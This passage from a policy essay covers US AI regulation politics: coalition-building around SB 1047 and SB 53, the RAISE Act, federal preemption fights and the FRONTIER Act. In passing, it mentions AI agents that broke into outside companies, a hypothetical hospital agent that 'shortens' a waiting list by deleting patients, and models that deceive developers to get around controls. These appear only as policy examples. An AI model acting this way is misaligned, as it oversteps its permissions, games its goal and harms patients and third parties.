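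*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material. The article argues that even this list overlooks harms in poorer countries, such as misinformation in Kenya. If a legislature can overlook present harms even when it focuses on the present, concern about extinction explains only part of why such harms are neglected.

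Such cases cannot settle the matter, because a list of laws that passed leaves out the bills nobody had time to draft. A randomised experiment could do better. Researchers would offer some state legislators a briefing on extinction, others one on present harms, and others one on an unrelated subject. Over the next session they would count each group's bills and hearing questions on discrimination, fraud and surveillance. If the legislators briefed on extinction did less about present harms than those briefed on the unrelated subject, the accusation would be right. If they did more, the two concerns would be reinforcing each other.

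If 10% of legislators normally sponsored such a bill and the extinction briefing cut that to 7%, the study would need about 1,350 legislators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, so a study of that size is possible, though legislators talk to each other, so some of the effect would spread between groups.

A cheaper study could use the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which very quickly made loss of control a national issue. Many state legislatures had finished their sessions by then, so it would be useful to compare the bills of early 2027 with those of early 2026. Researchers would also need to allow for the November elections, which changed who was writing the bills.

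## Can the three critical coalitions act together?

Legislators with little time for AI would find it easier to act if the industry's critics all asked for the same law. Ethics-pragmatists, ethics-activists and X-risk advocates already want several of the same rules, for different reasons. In California, some of them campaigned together for SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier models, and got it through both houses of the legislature before the governor vetoed it in September 2024. An alliance is therefore possible, but the weaker laws that California and New York have since adopted probably owe less to such an alliance than to concessions that the two governors and some AI companies could accept.

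### One rule, several reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) urged the near-term and long-term communities to cooperate through incompletely theorized agreements, an idea from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people support the same rule without agreeing on why it is right. Stix and Maas recommend this when a practical problem is urgent and nobody is likely to settle the underlying dispute soon. They credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

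The three coalitions could support the same rule without persuading each other of their reasons. Suppose the hospital group's AI agent shortens the waiting list by deleting patients from it, and a legislator proposes that developers must report such failures to the state. A pragmatist would support the rule because other hospitals could then fix the same fault. An activist would want a public record of what one company's products do to people who never agreed to them. An X-risk advocate would see the failure as an early case of a system pursuing a goal its makers did not intend.

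Stix and Maas also use history to argue that divided experts lose influence. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, which Stix and Maas say lost them a chance to engage politicians. The scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. These cases illustrate the argument but don't test it, because Stix and Maas chose them and many other things affected the results.

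They acknowledge that an agreement can break down over a question it never settled, and that an early deal may end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The partners may also agree only on something vague, such as "responsible" development. In the hospital example, the trouble would start when the legislator had to define how much harm counts as a failure worth reporting.

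Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University drew up a more concrete list in Lawfare in August 2024. (Toner had been on the OpenAI board that removed Altman.) They thought both "doomers" and "ethicists" could support six policies:

1. Public agencies get the money and staff to understand AI.
2. Governments fund better ways to measure what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are.
3. Independent auditors check companies' products and procedures, perhaps under a public body like the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies.
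4. A public system with investigative powers records AI incidents, as in aviation.
5. Developers of high-stakes systems disclose information such as training data, test results and how they manage risks.
6. Lawmakers decide who is liable when AI causes damage.

The list suits pragmatists and X-risk advocates better than it suits activists. AI Now has long complained that audits and disclosure don't prohibit any use of AI, and nothing on the list stops a system or shrinks a company. Companies can readily support better measurement, but compulsory audits and liability could be expensive for them.

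Others base the case for an alliance on a common opponent. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the danger comes from the same AI companies whichever harm one has in mind. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, written by a member of the safety camp, counts thirty Meta lobbyists working on AI and says that both camps supported the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order. It overstates the agreement on demands in claiming that everyone except the technology companies wants mandatory evaluations, since some activists doubt that evaluations would change much.

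### The case for staying apart

Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would lose sight of the risk of extinction. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, he warns that the field is "summoning spirits it cannot control". He told Transformer that popular causes, such as data-centre moratoriums and child safety, do not necessarily make good policy. The critics are not very united now. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between Hollywood writers on strike, neighbours protesting against a data centre and researchers who write about the singularity.

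*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* makes a narrower argument. It separates "load-bearing" politics, such as licensing and treaties, from "hobby politics", such as immigration or the Middle East, and warns that every hobby makes the movement less credible to people who disagree with its position. This is sensible advice about which causes to bring to a protest, but it is a weak objection to a joint bill on AI, because the partners could disagree about everything outside the bill.

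The fear of becoming partisan is more serious. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed SB 1047. After the veto, he urged the safety movement not to form an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation, because he thought this would turn the movement into a generic left-wing cause. He suggested splitting the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules, and working on each with the technology's supporters. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, replies that the bill was already a compromise and that its opponents had ignored every concession.

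Alex McCoy, an ally who works on relations with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, gives the opposite advice. He told Transformer that persuasion alone will never outweigh the industry's money, so the safety movement needs organised groups whose members vote. SB 1047 is a fair test of both views because its supporters included a union and a progressive economic group, and they wanted a detailed law.

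### What SB 1047 would have done

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill to cover models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered versions of these models that other developers had spent over $10 million training further. Kohler (2024) describes the final text's requirements in *All Eyes on Sacramento*. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol, publish it with sensitive parts removed, guard the model against theft, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

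The attorney general could have sued, and in some circumstances a court could have fined the developer up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

### Who supported it and who didn't

Three organisations sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction, and Encode Justice (now Encode) were concerned about catastrophe. Economic Security California Action wanted the public to share the benefits of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, which relied on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, the sponsors made a deal to include Economic Security California Action's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who cannot afford their own.

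The sponsors openly gave different reasons for backing the bill. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action wanted to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power", the California State Senate reported. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED that people could support the bill without finding extinction plausible, because AI could also help hackers or people who design biological weapons. This was close to a textbook incompletely theorized agreement, except that the partners also traded provisions over CalCompute, which works only as long as each of them gets something.

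However, parts of the ethics side were missing from the alliance. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists 39 supporters. Most were AI safety groups, small technology firms and investors, and the others included the service workers' union SEIU California and the Latino Community Foundation. Neither the AI Now Institute nor DAIR was on the list, and two digital-rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, would support the bill only if legislators amended it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined later. Ball complained that some of the actors dismissed the risk of catastrophe and simply disliked AI. They were entitled to support the bill anyway, but their support was weak evidence of whether they would defend its details.

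Ball argued in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that effective altruists had driven the bill and that nearly everyone else concerned opposed it. The union's support counts against this, as does the role of the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. She had written that year's bill on discrimination by automated decision tools, a typical pragmatist measure, and her committee strengthened SB 1047 by requiring outside audits and removing an exemption that let developers certify a model as harmless before training it.

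The bill's opponents also had an incompletely theorized agreement. The same analysis lists 19 organisations against it, including associations of fuel retailers, land title insurers and companies that supply roadwork barriers, none of which trains frontier models. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said the bill would entrench the largest developers, yet Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared that people would stop building on open models if someone else might have to shut those models down.

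Concessions in August won over some companies but not the trade groups. Legislators dropped a planned regulatory division and the criminal penalties for perjury. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a standard from negligence law, and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for some of these changes, then gave the bill measured support, and Elon Musk endorsed it. An industry coalition still called the bill "fundamentally flawed" in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) and asked for a national approach. The Senate had first passed the bill 32 to 1. The Assembly passed the final version 49 to 15, and the Senate agreed to it with nine votes against.

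### The veto

Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, used the argument about distraction against the bill, saying it dealt with hypothetical risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as discrimination, deepfakes and job losses. Wiener replied that other bills dealt with many of those. His answer was reasonable, but because the bill left out present harms, an opponent could quote the ethics camp against a bill that part of the camp supported.

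Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. With this second objection, he applied the pragmatists' principle of regulating uses against a bill that a leading pragmatist had helped to write.

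Astral Codex Ten calls Newsom's reasons an excuse and points to lobbying by wealthy allies such as the investor Ron Conway. Conway's influence is plausible, but the account is openly partisan and does not show whether Newsom changed his mind, or why. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law. On that view, the bill would mostly have spelled out that duty, so the argument over whether to impose liability was partly beside the point.

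### What survived in the later laws

Newsom appointed a group of experts, co-led by Li, to propose a better approach. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed many of their recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with rules close to California's. A super PAC backed by AI investors campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress. Illinois legislators took up a frontier-model bill, SB 315, in 2026.

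| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, risk assessment, yearly outside audit | Publish a risk framework and a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers | Publish a risk framework |
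| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Supporters | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action, SEIU California, SAG-AFTRA, Musk, Anthropic (with reservations) | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, TechEquity Action, Common Sense Media, Anthropic | Encode; OpenAI and Anthropic (signed version) |

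The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and removed both independent audits that would have started in 2030 and protections for contractors who report dangers. They also let companies send their assessments of models used only in-house to the state in confidence instead of publishing them.

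Of the policies on Arnold and Toner's list, disclosure and incident reporting became law in both states. Audits and liability did not, although a pragmatist committee chair and the X-risk sponsors had both wanted audits. SB 53 can penalize a company for failing to publish its framework, follow it or report an incident, but it creates no new claim for the damage a model does. The provisions that drew support from more than one coalition and became law are therefore mainly those that burden companies least. California's whistleblower protections are a partial exception, because they could reveal things a company would rather hide.

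As the hospital example suggests, the definition of an incident also caused trouble. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Neither the deleted patients nor 100,000 women wrongly rejected by hiring software would normally reach that threshold, so SB 53's ethics and labour supporters backed a law that leaves out most of the harms they work on.

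Even X-risk advocates lost a good deal in SB 53's definition. When OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July 2026, nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Most of SB 53's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It is doubtful that the break-in qualified. SB 1047's wording fits the break-in much better. It would have covered a model that acted without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

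### A short demand with a long list of signatures

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

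The signatories are politically much more diverse than SB 1047's supporters, but this breadth has not made the demand vaguer. That counts against Leicht's worry that a broad coalition must blur its message. The organisers kept the demand clear by not adding other groups' causes. The condition of public support also gives people who care about consent a reason to sign without accepting any estimate of extinction risk.

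But signing committed nobody to much. The statement leaves open how to recognise superintelligence in advance, who would inspect the laboratories and what would happen to a country that refused. Stix and Maas's warning applies here, because Bannon and Rice might disagree as soon as someone proposed an international inspectorate. The statement is useful evidence that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, but weaker evidence that the signatories could agree on a bill.

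### Alliance or concessions?

The breadth of the alliance does not explain why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not. SB 1047 passed both houses with the support of a union, actors, safety researchers and a progressive group. Two of its three sponsors also sponsored SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53's supporters as a broad coalition of technology advocacy groups.

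The bill's contents changed far more, and so did the governor's stake in it, since his own experts had recommended much of what it contained. Some opponents also softened, including the California Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed SB 1047 outright but said it would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it. In New York, too, the legislature accepted strict duties and the governor insisted on lighter ones. Ball's advice to pass the pieces separately also looks fairly good in hindsight, since SB 53 contains the transparency rules and whistleblower protections he mentioned, though without the audits.

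The alliance may still have helped. Newsom probably would not have appointed his experts without the campaign for SB 1047, and a second veto would have been awkward after he had promised to keep working on the subject. Having a progressive sponsor did not make the issue partisan either. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Senate passed an early version 37 to 0, with Republicans voting in favor. Comparing only two governors cannot show how much each of these factors mattered.

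In California, ethics and labour groups campaigned for bills on catastrophic AI risk and got whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster that the legislature still had to fund. A harder test of the alliance would be whether safety groups campaign as hard for a bill that does nothing about extinction, such as one restoring Colorado's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

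## Should states, Congress or companies set the rules?

If Congress barred states from regulating AI developers, it would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the groups that campaigned for them would have to seek new rules from Congress. The technology industry and the Trump administration have sought such a bar since 2025. Ethics-pragmatists, ethics-activists and X-risk advocates have united against it more reliably than they have behind any bill. The industry has a good case for one national rule on how companies build frontier models, but a much weaker one for stopping states from regulating how employers and hospitals use AI. Neither side looks able to win outright in the Congress that meets in January 2027, so states will probably keep writing most of the rules.

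### Why the critics agree about preemption

Federal preemption means a federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Full preemption prevents states from adding their own rules. Floor preemption sets a national minimum that overrides weaker state laws but allows stricter ones.

Critics of AI disagree on most questions. X-risk advocates disagree with one another about a halt, and activists disagree with pragmatists about audits. But they share an interest in opposing federal preemption, because nearly every rule they have won came from a state, a city or a county. A broad federal ban on state and local rules would endanger most of those gains at once, and critics can oppose it without agreeing on what the states should do next. Companies also find fifty legislatures harder to manage than one Congress. CCIA, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, opposed a broad AI bill in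 Connecticut at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

In June 2026, two members of the House published a draft federal law that would have overridden some state rules for three years. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, among the groups that attacked this part of the draft. Two software trade associations, BSA and ITI, supported the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group focused on AI safety, had already run advertisements against preemption of state laws in the Democratic sponsor's home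 state.

The political parties divide much less neatly on this question. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter that month asking Congress to drop the preemption clause. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), 104 were Democrats, 98 were Republicans and one was an independent. Dario Amodei wants states to remain free to go beyond a single federal rule, even though Anthropic would save money if that were the only rule.

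### One market or fifty laboratories

The best argument for a single national rule is that a company trains a frontier model once, sells it everywhere and cannot easily train another for each state. The strictest state therefore sets the rule for people who cannot vote there. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

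State laws can also contradict each other. At a panel on 1 December, CCIA chief executive Matt Schruers said that some rules make online services verify their users' ages, while others restrict the personal information that services could collect or keep to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He expects small companies to suffer most and some services to leave the more difficult states. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, says "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would put America behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

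The contradiction over age checks is a problem, but it is unrelated to training frontier models. State rules on those models have become more alike since New York rewrote its act to resemble California's. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 of them, about one in nine, became law.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who wrote one of those frontier bills, made the opposing case on the same panel. He called the states "laboratories of democracy" because they can test different rules and give Congress examples to copy. Congress has already done some copying. California, New York and Illinois have each passed frontier laws, but only the Illinois law requires outside audits. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identifies it as the closest parallel to the audit scheme in the June draft. States can also act when Congress does not. Fiefia objected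 to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents suggests he is right about how fast AI changes.

State and local AI laws are useful as experiments only if somebody checks the results. New York City has enforced its bias-audit law since 2023, but nobody knows whether it has reduced discrimination. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before anyone could see whether it worked.

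The two arguments mostly apply to different kinds of regulation. The national market is a strong reason for one rule on training and testing the largest models, which only a few companies do, but a weak reason to stop a state from regulating a local hospital's use of AI in hiring. The National Governors Association proposed roughly this division on 22 November 2026, when it asked Congress to oversee national and international risks and leave states room to govern AI use in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Most attempts at preemption have sought to restrict states much more than this division would.

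### How the moratorium fell

The first and broadest attempt came in May 2025, when the House passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal rules in their place. Senate Republicans then tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it would fit the procedure for budget bills.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI regulation. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports that Public Citizen credited the defeat to Democrats, Republicans, social conservatives, parents' groups, medical professionals and children's online safety campaigners. Seventeen Republican governors and forty state attorneys general had written to Congress opposing the ban.

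Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the deciding figure. Her state had recently protected musicians against AI copies of their voices. She first agreed with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, to cut it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. A day later she abandoned the deal because she thought it would still let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass its own protections for children and privacy before preempting state laws, but did not object to preemption itself.

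The 99 votes overstate the opposition to the moratorium, because it was lost once Blackburn withdrew her support, and even Cruz then voted to remove it. The three critical coalitions had opposed it too, but Republicans held the majority, and those who turned against it spoke mainly about children, performers and states' rights, and little about extinction or hiring bias.

The administration soon tried again. In November 2025 President Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), and House Republican leaders considered attaching a ban to the annual defence bill, but that failed too. In March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*, they hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills. This would have addressed Blackburn's objection.

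### Pressure without a statute

Between these attempts, the administration acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, launched the Justice Department's task force against state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving BEAD money for anything other than building networks. BEAD is the federal programme that extends broadband to places without it.

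The order had some effect before anyone carried it out. The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming the state laws it considered onerous, but the threat to broadband funding still led Virginia's legislators to hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The delay may even have strengthened the threat, because a state that doesn't know which laws would put its funding at risk has a reason to avoid all of them. Even so, MultiState found that AI legislation kept increasing across the country.

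In Utah, the White House opposed a bill from a member of the president's own party. Fiefia's HB 286 would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. One primary cannot show what voters thought about AI, but opposing the White House on the issue evidently did not stop him from winning.

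On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It would stop states from regulating AI development, unduly burdening lawful uses of AI, or penalising developers when other people break the law with their models. States could still enforce general child-protection laws, including against AI-generated abuse material, an obvious concession after the Blackburn affair. The limit on penalising developers should worry ethics-pragmatists most, because it would shift responsibility away from the company that built a faulty model.

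On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. Under the ordinary legal doctrine of implied preemption, a state law gives way if it conflicts with federal law, even though Congress never said so. But Congress has passed no general AI law for Colorado's to conflict with, and an agency can use a policy statement only to explain how it reads existing laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC told the commission it "does not have the authority to preempt state law". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, says the same of the president. No court has tested either claim, partly because Colorado replaced its law first.

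### The FRONTIER Act

Only Congress can settle the matter. The bill that came closest to doing so was from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that she was persuaded by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities.

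Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It defined development broadly, as anything a developer does before deployment. The draft might have voided a state rule requiring the vendor of the hospital group's hiring software to test it for bias before selling it. The state could still have required the hospital group to test the software after buying it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft turned a floor for state legislation into a ceiling.

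In July the sponsors split the draft into eleven bills. They put its safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in three tiers set out in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
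| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Also publish a risk framework, register, and pass a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Also hire a federally licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The bill is much stricter than SB 53. A developer that broke its reporting duties for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, because each day counts as a separate violation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable 90-day periods. This power covers internal systems like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and it gives X-risk advocates something they failed to get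 in California.

The standard for passing an assessment is more doubtful. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who believed the accelerators' forecasts of cures and growth could approve a very dangerous model.

In exchange, section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. States would keep general laws, rules for organisations that use AI, protections for children and control of their own purchases. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports and sue for penalties. Unlike the June draft, section 9 has no expiry date. The meaning of "new" is unclear, though Trahan's office said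 the clause was aimed at the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The critics' interests differ more under this version than under the moratorium. Bias audits, notices to job applicants and data-centre moratoriums would remain in place, so pragmatists and activists would lose little. X-risk advocates would lose their state laws but gain a stronger federal one.

The wording still covers more than its sponsors probably intended. The bill's duties apply only to frontier developers, but section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, and the clause on incident reporting covers safety incidents "involving an AI model". If a small vendor's agent deleted patients from the hospital group's waiting list, the vendor would not have to report it to the federal government, because it has trained no model using anywhere near 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Yet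 a state that ordered such vendors to report these failures would arguably be imposing a new obligation on a developer, and the vendor could ask a court to strike down the order. The state might win, because the clause's heading mentions only "frontier AI". It could also require the hospital group to report instead. Butler's organisation has reason to worry about how courts will read "developer".

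Trahan changed the preemption clause on 19 November, after Democrats won control of Congress. Her new summary of the bill proposes floor preemption, but she has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

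### A stricter state audit under three regimes

One rule illustrates the difference between the versions. The July bill requires the largest developers to get an outside assessment at least every six months, in addition to the yearly compliance audit. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue does business in a strict state that requires four assessments a year and a lax one that requires one. Suppose also that each government accepts reports written for another.

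| Federal law | Strict state's rule | Lax state's rule | Assessments the developer needs each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Applies | Applies | 4 |
| Full preemption | Void | Void | 2 |
| Floor preemption | Applies | Gives way to the federal two | 4 |

The developer needs four assessments whether there is a federal floor or no federal law, because an assessment examines the developer and not its customers in a particular state. The industry complains that under a floor the strict state still decides for the whole country, so companies have accepted federal regulation without getting the uniformity they wanted in return. But if the strict state repealed its rule, the developer would need two assessments with a floor and only one with no federal law.

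A developer would be worse off if governments refused each other's reports, because it would need five assessments a year with no federal law and six with a federal minimum standard. Congress could avoid most of this duplication by requiring states to accept reports from federally licensed verifiers while letting states request additional reports. Companies would get a common format and the stricter rules would stay in place, which seems a better compromise than either side's opening position.

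A floor also requires somebody to decide which rules are stricter. A rule requiring four assessments a year is clearly stricter than one requiring two, but the comparison is harder if a state requires only one and chooses and pays the auditor itself. The state's assessments would be less frequent but more independent than those under the July bill, which has the company hire its own verifier. Fiefia says Utah's legislators are already worried about companies selecting and paying their auditors. Unless the new text names an official to judge such cases, they will go to court, where a company can ask the judge to apply the federal rule.

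### The White House accord

Companies have also offered to set some of the rules themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to NDTV Profit it is voluntary and not legally enforceable.

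The main argument for such an accord is speed. Six rival companies agreed to outside auditors while the FRONTIER Act sat in committee, and they could revise their promises as the technology changes without waiting for Congress to vote. They also know their own systems better than any legislator does. The accord may serve as a template for Congress, as the NIST framework did for Colorado.

The July bill and the accord are best compared by how they treat auditors. Under the bill, an auditor would need a federal licence and could see unredacted records. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of each report within 30 days. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could halt the work. Under the accord, a company that disliked its auditor's findings could ignore them or find another auditor. It would risk at most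 embarrassment, or perhaps a complaint that it had misled the public. Amodei, one of the accord's signatories, has said that self-regulation cannot be a complete solution.

The accord would also be an awkward replacement for state law. It covers the most advanced systems, so it does nothing for the woman the hospital group's software rejects. Accelerators who cite it as a reason for preemption would be asking states to give up enforceable rules for a promise about different systems. The accord is more useful as a supplement to state law, and it shows that the largest companies think they can afford outside auditors.

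### A Democratic Congress and a presidential veto

In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting it for the next Congress, in which Democrats will hold both chambers and full preemption is very unlikely to pass. Democrats may not choose Trahan's bill either, because Axios expected them to prefer their own framework. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

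Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that this favours light-touch regulation. He is right that it rules out the most demanding bills, but the veto gives Trump less leverage than it seems to, because using it would leave in force the state laws he has spent more than a year trying to remove. He needs a statute to remove them, so Democrats can wait. Jung, who works for TechFreedom and favours preemption, accepts that such a statute will take a bipartisan compromise.

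A compromise would probably combine strong federal rules for frontier developers with full preemption of state rules on the same narrow subject, and leave states free to regulate how people use AI. That is close to the July bill and to what the governors asked for. Whether it succeeds depends on whether X-risk advocates trust the Commerce Department to enforce the federal rules under a president who has told Congress that the standard should be minimally burdensome. If they don't, a federal floor that states can exceed would be safer for them, because California and New York could still act when Washington doesn't.

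None of the three December panelists predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah's next session. If Congress later passed the July text, the bill's rules on safety plans and incident reports would probably be void, but its protections for children would survive. Under Trahan's floor, Utah would keep any part that was stricter than the federal law. But the federal deadline of 72 hours would replace a rule like the one in HB 286, which gave companies 15 days to report an incident.

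## Money, staff and votes in the United States

Companies and campaigners will try to influence the new Congress, as well as Utah's legislators before they vote again on Fiefia's bill. They can lobby officials, pay for research and advocacy, help sympathetic people into government jobs, or spend money on elections. AI accelerators do all four and have the most money. X-risk advocates relied mainly on philanthropy until 2026, when a network that Anthropic helps fund spent about as much on the midterm elections as the accelerators' main network. Ethics-pragmatists and ethics-activists have no comparable funds. The election spending probably decided very few seats in November, and it is still unclear how much it changed what politicians will support.

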